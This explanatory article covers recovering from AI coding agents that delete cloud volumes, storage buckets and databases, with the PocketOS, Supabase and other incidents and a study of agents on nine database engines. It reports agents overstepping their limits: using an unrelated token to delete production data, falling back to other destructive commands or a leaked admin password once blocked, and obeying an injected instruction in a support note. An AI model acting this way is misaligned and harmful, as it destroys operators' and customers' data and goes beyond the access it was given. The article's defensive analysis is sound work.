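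An agent can also empty a disk with ordinary file commands. Railway's *Using Volumes* describes a command-line tool that can delete individual files from a volume, and on an AWS virtual machine an agent could reformat the disk. Neither action triggers Recycle Bin. If the agent then deletes the emptied disk, the operator can recover it from the bin, but it will still be empty. To recover the data, the operator needs a snapshot from before the wipe or a database log stored elsewhere.

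### A deletion on Friday evening

Suppose an agent deletes a volume on Friday at 18:00, and the first person to notice arrives on Monday at 09:00:

time to notice = 6 hours on Friday + 24 on Saturday + 24 on Sunday + 9 on Monday = 63 hours

If an agent deletes a volume on Friday at 18:00 and the operator tries to restore it on Monday at 09:00, a 48-hour grace period ended 15 hours earlier. NetApp's storage software keeps deleted volumes for at least 12 hours by default, so it might have purged this one as early as Saturday at 06:00. An AWS rule set to three days would leave nine hours to spare, but if Monday is a public holiday, the delay grows to 87 hours and the three days run out. The seven-day maximum covers both cases and adds at most a week of storage charges per deleted disk.

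A recovery request made just after the deadline is treated the same as one made long after it. In *Deleted data*, willykleitinho asked Railway's forum about two volumes a day after their deletion date and was told that the date is "a hard cutoff".

A busy production database is less likely to stay down all weekend unnoticed. The short grace period is more of a problem for archives, internal tools and small client sites that nobody opens between Friday and Monday. For these, an automatic check that the service is responding adds more protection than extending the grace period by a day, provided that someone receives the alert.

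### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It stored its production database on a Railway volume. On the afternoon of Friday, April 24, 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, which is meant for testing.

Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gives the company's account of the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent encountered a credential mismatch and, without being asked, tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume. It looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage the company's web domains, but it could also delete volumes. The agent deleted the production database with a single `volumeDelete` request, which Crane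 says took nine seconds.

When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether other environments shared the volume. A language model's explanation of its own behaviour isn't reliable evidence of the cause, although this one fits the rest of Crane's account.

Crane had no 48-hour undo because the request went through the API. The volume's backups disappeared from view along with it, and the newest backup he could still use was three months old. That backup was presumably stored elsewhere, since it survived the deletion, but he doesn't say where.

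Crane publicly contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

In the meantime, PocketOS restored the three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to pick up cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Companies that had signed up within the last three months had no account in the restored database, but the payment service was still billing them.

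Railway then recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's April 27 announcement and describes the recovery as apparently complete. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the recovery took two days. Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, wrote that the customer had all of its data back.

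This left PocketOS with two databases to combine. One had data up to Friday afternoon, and the other was three months out of date but presumably contained the bookings that customers had re-entered over the weekend. Crane wrote his post before the recovery, and Railway's account doesn't cover the merge, so it is unclear how much work it took or whether any weekend entries were lost.

Crane noticed the deletion almost immediately, so even a one-hour grace period would have been enough. If the agent's request had been handled like a dashboard deletion, he could have followed the emailed link and restored the database that afternoon.

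### Who was responsible

Crane blames both Cursor and Railway, and considers Railway's failures arguably worse. The agent had broken written rules against destructive actions, which he takes as proof that instructions to a model can't be the only safeguard. But he complains mainly about the infrastructure: the API required no confirmation, a token made for managing domains could delete a production volume, and the backups disappeared with the data.

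Abdelwahab responds that the API carried out an authorised request. He points out that Railway offered tokens with narrower access, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make that choice obvious. He also admits that the API should have had an undo. Railway added the 48-hour grace period to API deletions and now delays deleting the attached backups too.

Computing reports that many commenters on X at least partly blamed user error by PocketOS, because an agent working in staging had been able to reach live data.

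Railway has a good argument about authorisation, since a provider can't tell from a valid token whether a deletion is a mistake. But that is also why an undo matters so much, and on this point the evidence favours Crane. Railway's staff knew that the API call had no undo, because one of them had explained this eleven days before the PocketOS deletion to antjanlaban, who had just lost production data through the same call. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* did warn that the call would permanently delete the volume and its data, but the warning helps only if someone reads it before sending the request.

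Crane, relying on Railway's documentation, says the backups were stored in the same volume as the data. But Abdelwahab says a cascading delete made them "look unavailable", which suggests that at least some of the data still existed. Either way, one request left Crane without his database or any recent backup he could restore himself.

### What Railway keeps after a deletion

Abdelwahab writes that Railway makes offsite "disaster backups" of every customer's data, even if the customer hasn't set up backups, in case of events such as a hardware failure or the loss of a data centre. The PocketOS data came from a copy that Railway held, but he doesn't say whether it was one of these or one of the ordinary backups that had disappeared from the dashboard.

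Railway's other statements are hard to reconcile with this. *Changelog #0288*, which announced the API change on May 1, says that API deletions had previously left "no recovery path", although Railway had recovered a volume deleted through the API only days earlier. The employee who answered antjanlaban in April didn't mention disaster backups, even though the customer had asked specifically about copies in Railway's infrastructure. In May, another employee told gcerdas16 that Railway keeps no snapshots after the 48 hours. Railway's Postgres guide still lists offsite dumps as the only copies that survive a deletion.

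Timing may explain some of the differences between these statements. If Railway keeps disaster backups for only a few days, PocketOS could have asked in time and gcerdas16 too late. "No recovery path" could also mean that customers had no way to recover the data themselves. Neither explanation fits the answer antjanlaban got, unless the employee didn't know about the disaster backups or Railway restores from them only in exceptional cases. Railway hasn't published a retention period for these backups or a promise to restore from them on request, so customers shouldn't count on them.

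There is stronger evidence for the 48-hour undo. In a later thread, *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, a customer complained that a volume was still listed after several attempts to delete it, and the support bot replied that the volume was in its 48-hour retention window. The guide's warning about offsite dumps is therefore too pessimistic for the first two days after a deletion, but accurate after that.

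As of December 2026, Railway's page on using volumes doesn't mention deletion or the 48-hour grace period, although Railway support refers customers to separate instructions for restoring a deleted volume.

Railway's pages also disagree about what happens to newer backups when a customer restores an older one. The Postgres guide says the restore removes all of them, while the backups page says they stay on the previous volume, which remains in the project. Until Railway resolves the contradiction, a customer should export the current database to a file outside Railway before restoring an older backup.

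## Recovering deleted or overwritten files in object storage

Applications usually keep uploaded files, such as photos, invoices and homework attachments, outside the database in object storage. An object is a stored file with its name (or key) and some descriptive data, and a bucket is a container for objects. The best-known services are Amazon S3, Google Cloud Storage and Azure Blob Storage. Azure calls its objects blobs and its buckets containers.

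To change an object, a program normally has to upload a complete new file under the same name, which replaces the old one. An agent can therefore destroy files without deleting anything. For example, it might run a faulty script that replaces every product photo with a blank image under the same filename, and nobody may notice until a customer opens a picture. Recovery then depends on whether the service kept the earlier files.

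### How S3 versioning works

S3 keeps earlier files only if the customer has switched on versioning, which is off by default. AWS's *How S3 Versioning works* uses the example of a file called `photo.gif`, stored as version 111111. Three kinds of request affect it differently:

- **Overwrite.** Someone uploads a new `photo.gif`. S3 stores it as version 121212 and makes it the current version, while 111111 stays in the bucket.
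- **Plain delete.** Someone asks S3 to delete `photo.gif` without naming a version. S3 removes nothing and adds a delete marker, a placeholder that becomes the current version. Anyone who opens the file now gets a "404 Not Found" error, but a request for version 121212 still works.
- **Delete that names a version.** Someone asks S3 to delete version 121212 of `photo.gif`. S3 removes that version permanently and adds no marker.

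Once a version has gone, there is generally no way for S3 to recover it, according to AWS's *Troubleshooting versioning*.

Everyday tools send plain deletes, so if an agent runs `aws s3 rm --recursive` on a versioned bucket, the bucket looks empty in a normal file listing but still holds every file. An operator who finds an empty bucket should list its versions before assuming the data is lost.

One command switches versioning on:

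```
aws s3api put-bucket-versioning --bucket course-files \
  --versioning-configuration Status=Enabled
```

AWS recommends waiting 15 minutes after turning on versioning before uploading or deleting anything. Files already in the bucket stay as they are, and S3 keeps them as old versions if someone later overwrites them. Changing a file's tags doesn't create a version, so versioning can't reverse tag changes.

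### Restoring one file

To undelete a file, the operator deletes its delete marker, as AWS's *Managing delete markers* explains. The newest remaining version then becomes current again. The first command below lists the versions and markers, and the second removes the marker:

```
aws s3api list-object-versions --bucket course-files --prefix photo.gif
aws s3api delete-object --bucket course-files --key photo.gif \
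  --version-id MARKER_ID
```

The second command can also permanently delete a version, so if the operator pastes in the photo's ID instead of the marker's, S3 destroys the photo.

An overwritten file has no marker to remove. The operator copies the good version over the damaged one:

```
aws s3api copy-object --bucket course-files --key photo.gif \
  --copy-source "course-files/photo.gif?versionId=111111"
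```

Copying also works for deleted files, and it's the safer method because it only adds a version. The person or script doing it needs permission to read old versions and upload files, but not to delete versions.

### Restoring a million files

At this scale the operator needs a script. To restore deleted files, the script must list every version in the bucket, find the delete markers that the agent created, and remove them. S3 returns up to 1,000 entries per listing request and accepts up to 1,000 deletions per deletion request. Each deleted file has at least two entries, the marker and one version, so a million files need about 2,000 listing requests and 1,000 deletion requests. If each request takes a second, the job runs for 50 minutes, or less if the script sends several requests at a time.

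The script should select delete markers by time. In a bucket that has been in use for years, clearing every marker would also restore files that people deleted on purpose, perhaps because a customer asked for their personal data to be removed. It's sensible to run the script on one folder first and check the result.

Overwritten files take longer to recover because each needs its own copy request, and the script has to find the version that was current just before the damage. S3 Batch Operations, an AWS service that applies one action to a long list of files, can do the copying.

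Google Cloud has a built-in bulk restore. The operator chooses a time range and, optionally, a filename pattern, and the service restores the matching files in the background. The job might take an hour or more to begin, according to Google Cloud's *Use soft-deleted buckets*. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* puts the speed at about 10 million files an hour, so a million files would take about six minutes once the job starts. A billion would take about 100 hours, more than half the default seven-day grace period. Google Cloud recommends a longer grace period for very large buckets.

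If an application has already uploaded a new file under the deleted file's name, restoring the deleted file replaces the new one. The new file is then soft-deleted, so the operator can still recover it. Google puts restored files in its Standard storage class, whatever class they were in before, so the operator may want to move a large archive back to cheaper storage.

On Azure, a storage task can restore millions of blobs across several accounts using conditions the operator sets. If both versioning and soft delete are on, undeleting a blob brings back all of its soft-deleted versions but doesn't make any of them current. Microsoft says the operator must then copy the right version to make it current.

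### S3, Google Cloud and Azure compared

| | S3 versioning | Google Cloud soft delete | Azure soft delete | Azure versioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On by default? | No | Yes | No | No |
| How long old files last | Until someone or a rule deletes them | 7 days, adjustable up to 90 | 1 to 365 days | Until someone or a rule deletes them |
| Can the customer undo deletion of the bucket? | No | Yes | Only with container soft delete | Only with container soft delete |
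| Cost | Normal rate for the full size of every version | Normal rate until the grace period ends | Normal rate until the grace period ends | Normal rate, sometimes only for the changed parts |

Google Cloud best protects customers who have never opened the settings, because it turns on soft delete by default. However, an administrator can change that default for new buckets or switch it off. Instaclustr, which runs databases for other companies, switched soft delete off on the buckets it manages, reasoning that its backups already stay there for seven days and that soft delete would add a charge. Those backups help if someone deletes data from a database, but not if someone deletes the backups themselves.

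On Google Cloud, an operator can set the grace period for a bucket with one command:

```
gcloud storage buckets update gs://course-files --soft-delete-duration=30d
```

The new period applies only to files deleted after the change. If an agent deletes files and then switches soft delete off, those files can still be recovered for their original period, but any files it deletes afterward are permanently deleted. The same is true on Azure.

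Google Cloud also restores whole buckets. The web console can restore a bucket and its files together, while the command line restores an empty bucket, so the operator has to restore the files separately. As with Azure storage accounts, neither method works while a new bucket has the old name, so an operator who has already rebuilt the bucket with Terraform must delete the new one first. Soft delete doesn't help if someone deletes the whole Google Cloud project, which has its own grace period.

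Azure splits this protection across more features. According to Microsoft's *Choosing between blob soft delete and blob versioning*, both features are off by default, and neither can restore a deleted container. Restoring a container requires container soft delete, which Microsoft (2021) turned on for new storage accounts created in the Azure portal, with a seven-day grace period. An account created by a script or an agent may not have it, so it's worth checking.

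Microsoft says in its guide to blob soft delete that files in a deleted storage account can't be recovered, but it also lists recovering a deleted account from the portal as an option. Both can be true if this 14-day account recovery is separate from soft delete.

Azure soft delete also has gaps that an agent could run into:

- Accounts with a hierarchical namespace, which gives them real folders and is common for data analysis, are protected against deletion but not overwriting. Versioning isn't available for them.
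- Overwriting a blob in the archive tier, Azure's cheapest storage, destroys the old contents permanently.
- A blob that reaches an expiry date set by a program doesn't become soft-deleted.

### How old versions disappear

The simplest reason recovery fails is that the customer enabled versioning too late. S3 keeps earlier versions only from that point, so a file overwritten the day before has no earlier version to restore.

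A lifecycle rule, which automatically deletes files or moves them to cheaper storage after a set number of days, can also remove the good copy. Customers commonly use one to delete old versions after 30 days, because S3 otherwise keeps them and charges for them indefinitely. Suppose an agent overwrites a shop's photos with blank images on 1 March. The good photos become old versions that day, and S3 deletes them around 31 March. The rule leaves the blank images alone because they are the current versions. Someone therefore has to notice the damage and repair it within those 30 days.

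An agent with access to a bucket's settings could also add a lifecycle rule. If the rule expires both current files and old versions after one day, S3 will empty the bucket within a few days without receiving another delete request. S3 applies its rules about once a day, so an operator who spots the change quickly has some time to remove the rule. Google Cloud offers more protection because it soft-deletes files removed by a lifecycle rule and keeps them for the full grace period.

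The most dangerous case for an S3 customer starts with a safety feature. S3 refuses to delete a bucket that still contains anything, including old versions and delete markers. Suppose an agent has to remove a bucket that it believes is unused:

1. It asks S3 to delete the bucket and gets an error because the bucket isn't empty.
2. It deletes all of the files with plain deletes, which S3 turns into delete markers.
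3. It tries again and gets the same error.
4. It writes a short script that lists every version and marker and deletes each by its ID.
5. S3 deletes the bucket.

The operator could still recover everything after step 3, but nothing after step 4. The script in step 4 is a standard fix for a common error message, and an agent focused on finishing its task could easily write it. The PocketOS agent did something similar when it deleted a volume to fix a credential problem.

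Infrastructure-as-code tools can also delete a bucket and every version of every file in it if a single setting is on. Terraform's is called `force_destroy`, and it's off by default. When it's off, an attempt to destroy a bucket that contains files fails, and the files survive. CDK, AWS's own tool for defining resources in code, has a similar option called `autoDeleteObjects`. Developers use these options to clear away test buckets without errors, and the setting can end up in production when someone copies the configuration.

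An operator can search the Terraform files for `force_destroy = true`, remove it from any bucket that matters, and apply the change to update the state file.

The step 4 script does less damage on Google Cloud and Azure. When someone deletes an old version on Google Cloud, it becomes soft-deleted, and nobody can remove it before the grace period ends. Azure also keeps deleted versions for the grace period if the customer has switched on both versioning and soft delete. Microsoft's comparison of the two features mentions instructions for permanently deleting soft-deleted versions early, so this protection is weaker than Google's.

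S3 customers can get closer to this with MFA delete, which requires a second form of authentication, such as a code from a device, for any request that deletes a version or changes the versioning setting. An agent with only an access key would fail at step 4. But S3 doesn't allow lifecycle rules on a bucket with MFA delete, so someone has to clear out old versions by hand. A retention lock on the versions would also stop the script.

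### What keeping old versions costs

Suppose a company stores 2 TB of files, rewrites a tenth of them each day and keeps the old versions for 30 days. Once the first 30 days have passed:

extra storage = 2 TB × 0.1 per day × 30 days = 6 TB

In 2024, Google Cloud gave a list price of $0.02 per GB per month for standard storage in its us-central1 region. At that rate:

extra cost = 6,000 GB × $0.02 = $120 a month

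The live files cost $40 a month, so the total is $160. With the default seven-day grace period, the extra storage would be 1.4 TB, or $28 a month. The same calculation applies, at AWS's prices, to S3 versions that a rule deletes after 30 days.

The bill depends much more on how many files change than on how much of each file changes. S3 stores every version as a complete file, so changing one line in a 1 GB file adds another 1 GB. If the company made a small edit to every file every day, it would store an extra 2 TB × 30, or 60 TB, and pay an extra $1,200 a month. Azure can charge less for small edits, because it bills only for the changed blocks if the program uploads just those blocks and the files stay in the same storage tier.

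Temporary files can also make soft delete expensive, since the customer pays to store a file for a week when it was needed for only a minute. Google Cloud recommends putting temporary files in a separate bucket with soft delete turned off. This saves money without shortening the protection for other files.

### Reported cases

As of December 2026, there appears to be no well-documented public case of an AI agent deleting or emptying a bucket, with or without versioning. Object storage recovery mechanisms are well documented, but they have been little tested on deletions by agents.

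*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) counts 65 incidents between September 2023 and May 2026 in which an agent deleted data or destroyed code. This category includes "cloud resources torn down", so some of the incidents may have involved buckets, but the two deletions the paper describes are PocketOS and a wiped Windows drive. The summary of Adversa AI's *Nine AI coding agent incidents that ended with deleted data* mentions wiped drives, dropped database tables and an AWS outage, but no bucket. The AI Incident Database's entry on DataTalks.Club, *Incident 1424*, doesn't list a bucket among the destroyed resources either.

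Cyera, where Halamish and Tokarev work, and Adversa AI both sell security products, which gives them a reason to look hard for such incidents. The lack of cases could mean that agents rarely delete buckets, or that operators restore the files themselves and never publish anything. Halamish and Tokarev believe data-loss incidents are significantly underreported.

One television production may have lost files from object storage. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that the lost season was on a production server, which could have used almost any kind of storage.

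The closest well-described comparison involves Dropbox, which copies files between a user's computer and the cloud and keeps earlier versions. On November 4, 2026, University of Chicago law professor William Baude asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes. Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that Baude returned from lunch to find his autumn syllabus and a year of constitutional law notes deleted. He restored everything from Dropbox's version history, which Claude couldn't reach.

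This resembles a plain delete on a versioned bucket, where the files disappear from view but the service keeps the earlier versions. We can't infer from it what would happen if an agent had a credential that could also delete those versions.

A second case that Cross describes comes closer to that, though nobody has independently verified it. In September 2026, a developer told a Claude Code agent to change only a test copy of a project. The agent reportedly deleted about 48,000 of the original files in 103 seconds, after a Windows directory junction (a link between folders) made them appear to be part of the copy. The project had a version history in Git, the standard tool for tracking code changes, but the agent deleted the local copy of that history too.

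## Recovering from destructive statements run inside a database

An agent can delete all the data in a database without deleting any cloud resources. When it logs in to the database and runs `DROP TABLE orders`, the command goes directly to the database engine, the software that stores the tables and answers queries, such as PostgreSQL or MySQL. The engine drops the table if the login has permission, and the cloud provider's control plane never receives a request.

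Deletion protection and soft delete don't help when an agent runs a destructive statement inside a database, because they apply only to requests to delete the server or its disk.

Four SQL commands cause most of the damage. `DROP TABLE` removes a table and its structure, and `TRUNCATE` empties it but keeps the structure. `DELETE` removes the rows that match a condition, or every row if the agent omits the condition. `UPDATE` overwrites values, so a mistaken one can ruin a table's data without changing its row count.

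Backups are more likely to survive a destructive statement than a server deletion. If an agent only drops a table, the server and its backups remain, and the customer can use point-in-time recovery to restore the database to the minute before the command. A customer who never had backups can recover the data only if the database engine can undo the command, and it usually can't.

An agent may have a valid database connection that nobody decided to give it. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* traces one agent's wipe to a leftover settings file. The agent was working in a throwaway copy of the project on a developer's machine, and the file in that copy contained owner-level credentials for the production database from an old debugging session.

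### What the engine can undo

Databases group changes into transactions. Until a program commits a transaction, which makes its changes permanent, it can cancel all of them with `ROLLBACK`:

```
BEGIN;
DROP TABLE orders;
ROLLBACK;
```

On PostgreSQL and SQLite, the third line restores the table. MySQL and MariaDB commit any open transaction before they drop a table, so the rollback cannot restore it. All four engines can roll back a `DELETE`. PostgreSQL can also roll back a `TRUNCATE`, but it cannot drop a whole database inside a transaction.

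Most database tools commit each command as soon as it finishes unless someone opens a transaction first. On PostgreSQL, an operator can tell the agent to open a transaction, make its change and report how many rows it affected. The operator then decides whether to commit. The affected table may be locked in the meantime, so the operator needs to decide promptly. On MySQL, the same routine protects against a bad `DELETE` but not a dropped table.

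After the commit, very few engines offer an undo. This table shows what each one can bring back with its default settings and no backup:

| Engine | Dropped table | Table emptied with `TRUNCATE` | Deleted or overwritten rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB | No | No | No |
| SQLite | No | It has no such command | No |
| ClickHouse | Yes, for 480 seconds | No | No |
| Cassandra | Yes | Yes | No |

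Apache Cassandra, a database that spreads its data over many servers, takes a snapshot of a table just before anyone drops or truncates it. The `auto_snapshot` setting in `cassandra.yaml` controls this and is `true` by default. To restore the data, the operator recreates the table if the agent dropped it, then loads the snapshot with `nodetool import`. The snapshot is on the same disks as the live data, so deleting the server also deletes the snapshot.

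ClickHouse, a database for analysing large amounts of data, delays the removal of a dropped table for eight minutes. During that time one command brings it back:

```
UNDROP TABLE orders;
```

If an agent drops the table at 14:00, the command can restore it until 14:08, unless the agent added `SYNC` to the drop, which removes the table immediately. The server setting `database_atomic_delay_before_drop_table_sec` controls the delay. An operator who wants more than eight minutes can raise it in advance, but dropped tables will then stay on disk longer.

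Engines that don't use tables have the same problem. Apache Kafka stores streams of messages in topics and can't restore a deleted topic. An agent can also shorten how long Kafka keeps messages, and by default Kafka starts deleting those past the new limit within five minutes. OpenSearch, a search engine, can restore data from snapshots, but only if someone has set up a place to store them.

Valkey, which holds its data in memory and periodically saves it to a file, is the most awkward to recover. Its `FLUSHALL` command empties every database on the server, and when Kaya and colleagues tried it, Valkey immediately replaced the saved file with an empty one. `FLUSHDB`, which empties only one database, leaves the old file in place until the next scheduled save, so an operator can copy it before then. Valkey can also log every command, though this is off by default. If logging was on, the operator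 can delete the flush command from the end of the log and replay the rest.

All other damage calls for a backup, ideally with the log that point-in-time recovery replays. People who run their own database server can't assume that this log exists. PostgreSQL doesn't archive its log by default, MySQL keeps one by default and MariaDB doesn't. Two commands show the current state:

```
SHOW archive_mode;                -- PostgreSQL
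SHOW VARIABLES LIKE 'log_bin';    -- MySQL and MariaDB
```

SQLite stores a database as a single file and has no log that can bring an old copy up to date, so a restore loses everything written since someone last copied the file.

### 22 scripted mistakes

In November 2026, Kaya and colleagues published the most detailed measurements so far of how much these differences matter. They develop LibreDB Studio, an open-source database tool, and sell a commercial product, so they have a financial interest in the subject. They registered their hypotheses before collecting data and published the code and trial records, which makes the work easier to check.

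The experiment used an imaginary shop with a production database and a staging copy for testing. Every 50th production row was marked as protected. A mistake counted as permanent loss if it destroyed or altered protected rows that the task gave no reason to touch, and the database engine's own recovery tools couldn't restore them.

In the first part of the study, a script, with no AI model involved, made 22 typical mistakes on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. These included dropping a table, deleting rows without a condition, and running a staging cleanup against production. The script made each mistake once with no preparation and once with the minimum backup that the vendor documents. That backup was a full copy plus the archived log on PostgreSQL, an export of the application's databases plus the log on MySQL and MariaDB, and a copy of the database file on SQLite.

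| Engine | Permanent loss without a backup, out of the mistakes that apply | Permanent loss with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 17 of 21 | None |
| MySQL | 18 of 21 | None |
| MariaDB | 18 of 21 | None |
| SQLite | 15 of 17 | None |

Without a backup, the choice among these four engines hardly mattered. Of the 21 mistakes that could be compared, only dropping a table in a transaction that was then rolled back had different outcomes across engines.

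The last column shows that the documented recipes work from start to finish. It doesn't show how much data a real operator would lose, because the script took each backup right after loading the data and no orders were added before the mistake. A shop that copies its SQLite file once a night would also recover its protected rows but could lose up to a day of sales records.

One of the scripted mistakes created a new administrator account. Restoring PostgreSQL removed that account, because the full copy includes the server's users. On MySQL and MariaDB it survived the restore, because an export of the application's databases contains no accounts and replaying the log doesn't remove them. Someone who recovers either engine this way should therefore look through the user list as well:

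```
SELECT user, host FROM mysql.user;
```

### Agents on nine engines

In the second part, Kaya and colleagues gave live agents ordinary jobs, such as freeing disk space, clearing out the staging database or repairing a report that kept failing, and each job contained a trap. Six small open-weight models (which anyone can download) ran on a single laptop and completed 9,468 trials on nine engines. Four of the models completed most of the trials. Each engine got 432 main trials with the login that its quick-start guide provides, usually an administrator's, and all except SQLite got another 432 with a restricted login. There were no prepared backups.

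The table shows the number of trials out of 432 in which protected rows disappeared or changed. The "Original rows" count excludes trials that damaged only a backup copy of the orders table, which the researchers had placed in the production database next to the original.

| Engine | Loss before any undo | Loss after the engine's undo | Loss of original rows | Loss of original rows, restricted login |
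|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 62 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ClickHouse | 68 | 17 | 17 | 15 |
| MongoDB | 30 | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| OpenSearch | 47 | 47 | 14 | 13 |
| Kafka | 49 | 49 | 14 | 0 |
| Valkey | 57 | 57 | 48 | 0 |
| PostgreSQL | 59 | 59 | 21 | 21 |
| MySQL | 66 | 66 | 31 | 29 |
| SQLite | 67 | 67 | 27 | SQLite has no logins |

Agents damaged Cassandra and ClickHouse about as often as the other engines, or more often, but the engines differed in how much could be recovered. Cassandra's automatic snapshots undid all 62 losses. MySQL and SQLite had no way to undo theirs, so about 15% of their trials ended with unrecovered losses.

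Both low figures are best cases. Kaya and colleagues added the recovery test for these two engines after seeing the first results, and it replayed each mistake and tried the undo within seconds. The quick undo matters little on Cassandra, where the snapshot doesn't expire within minutes, but it matters a lot on ClickHouse, where a person who noticed a dropped table after ten minutes would have been too late to undo it. One more ClickHouse trial lost data, but the researchers left it out because its replay didn't quite match the original.

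The MySQL figure may be too high for an ordinary server. MySQL's log is on by default, but the researchers loaded the data with logging off and cleared the log before each trial. A recently created server that still had its entire log could have rebuilt its tables from that log.

In 215 of the 392 trials without a restricted login that ended in permanent loss, the agent destroyed only the backup copy. One task accounted for 154 of these. Its instructions were to remove everything in production except five named tables, which didn't include the backup, so the agents were following instructions. In the other 61 trials, the agent was short of disk space and the backup was the easiest thing to drop. The backup wasn't independent, because it was in the same database and under the same login as the original rows. Those rows survived, but an operator would have had no backup to recover from after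 the next mistake.

Excluding those trials, agents destroyed original rows in 177 trials, or a little under 5%. This rate doesn't predict how often an agent will wipe a real database, because eight of the twelve main tasks contained a trap. The test's layout also affected the rate. On Valkey, the production data was in database 0, where every connection starts, and in 23 trials an agent trying to empty staging didn't switch databases and emptied production instead.

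The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of engine. With the quick-start login, the rate of permanent loss ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% of trials across the four main models. Being better at using an engine didn't make an agent safe. The models completed only 8% of ordinary tasks on Kafka and 26% on Valkey, yet they destroyed data there nearly as often as on PostgreSQL, because deleting a topic or flushing a database takes one short command and no knowledge of its contents.

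These numbers call for caution mainly because the models were small. The largest had 35 billion parameters, far fewer than the commercial models behind Claude Code or Cursor, and a stronger model might make fewer mistakes or more thorough ones. The shop's data was also synthetic and small. The database engines ran in containers on the laptop rather than as managed services, so the results don't reflect provider defaults such as RDS's automated backups.

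### What a restricted login changed

The usual advice is to give an agent least privilege, meaning a login with only the permissions its work requires. Kaya and colleagues created such logins by following each vendor's documentation where it gave suitable instructions. On PostgreSQL and MySQL, the resulting login could read, add, change and delete rows, but couldn't drop or truncate tables.

The restricted login protected the backup copy. It cut the number of trials with any kind of permanent loss from 59 to 22 on PostgreSQL and from 66 to 30 on MySQL, mostly because agents could no longer drop the copy. It had almost no effect on the loss of original rows on these two engines, as the last two columns of the table show, or on OpenSearch and ClickHouse.

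The agents mostly destroyed original rows with commands that the login allowed because an application needs them. In the disk-space task, agents that were refused `TRUNCATE` or `DROP TABLE` sometimes used `DELETE` on the same table instead, in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. In another task, agents were asked to summarize recent support notes, one of which contained an instruction for "automated assistants" to delete every cancelled order. On the four SQL engines where most agents read that note (PostgreSQL, MySQL, SQLite and ClickHouse), they followed the instruction between 35% and 48% of the time.

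On Valkey and Kafka, the restricted login reduced the loss of original rows to zero, because nearly all of the damage had come from flushing databases and deleting topics or messages, and applications usually don't need those permissions. On Cassandra, the permission to change rows also covers `TRUNCATE`, so the restricted login couldn't stop an agent from emptying a table, but the automatic snapshot preserved the data.

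A filter that blocks dangerous commands before they reach the database can stop some mistakes that a restricted login allows. In the scripted tests, the restricted login stopped none of the six careless updates of a whole table, while the stricter of two filters stopped all six. However, the same people wrote the filter and the test mistakes in the same week, so the perfect score isn't surprising. Neither method stopped a cleanup meant for staging from running on production, because every command in it was legitimate.

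The researchers had also left an administrator's password in one of the application's tables. In the main trials with the restricted login, 106 agents saw the password and 24 used it, usually after the engine had blocked an operation they attempted. Two of those 24 trials ended in permanent loss.

The statistics are weaker than the number of trials suggests. Agents nearly always behaved the same way when the researchers reran a task, so each engine has only about a dozen independent tests, and with that few, the change in original-row loss is not clear-cut for any engine. Kaya and colleagues also devised the original-row measure after seeing the results. Still, the pattern follows directly from what each login permits, because a mistaken deletion will succeed if the agent is allowed to delete rows. There is no obvious reason why a larger model would avoid this.

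### The Supabase reset

On July 28, 2026, an agent emptied a live database with a command meant to compare two designs. The database belonged to a personal project on Supabase, a hosted PostgreSQL service. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the database through Claude Code's "ultracode" mode and had allowed it to run commands and repair the table structure without asking.

The project used Prisma, a tool that links an application to its database and manages changes to the tables. Developers record each change as a migration, a file of SQL commands that run in order. Older versions of Prisma work out what a database should look like by replaying all the migrations in a second, disposable database called the shadow database. Prisma normally creates this itself, but many hosting companies don't allow that, so the developer has to supply the address of a database to use. Prisma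 wipes whatever is at that address at the start of every run, without asking for confirmation, as Madden explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026), a post on Prisma's blog.

Claude ran `prisma migrate diff` and gave the live database's address as that of the shadow database. According to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a report for the Russian security site SecurityLab, Prisma reset all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from an outdated migrations folder. The site lost nearly 130 entries about software tools, the settings for 21 comparison pages, and its users, reviews and likes. The tables for blog posts and API keys were missing afterwards because the old migrations had never included them.

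Claude stopped a few minutes later to check for damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. Operators can't rely on an agent to report damage this quickly and accurately.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) quotes the opening of the developer's own account, a Reddit post. The developer had wanted to try Claude Code after hearing a lot about it, and complains that it wiped the entire database within ten minutes, which the weaker models that built the project had never done.

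The developer recovered part of the data from backups. Antipov reports that the developer recovered more from other places where it had survived, but still had to rebuild the site and refill the database. According to the AI Incident Database, the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content. Neither account identifies the backups, which could have been Supabase's or files the developer had exported. Neither lists what came from a backup and what the developer re-entered by hand.

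Some of the lost data would have been much easier to replace than the rest. A developer can rewrite the tool entries and comparison pages, and can recreate two missing tables if the current design is still in the code. Users' reviews and likes usually exist only in the database. It is unclear whether those were recovered, since "most of the content" could include or exclude them.

Another agent may have done something similar on the same service, Supabase. In *Critical Bug Report*, a user describes asking Google's coding tool Antigravity, running Gemini 3.1 Pro, to look into a problem with administrator access. The user stopped a command that was failing to connect and then found the whole database empty. The agent said it had deleted everything while trying to reset the administrator's password, though that may not be what happened. The user had only a few active clients and began recovering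 their information by hand.

### The same mistake at Railway
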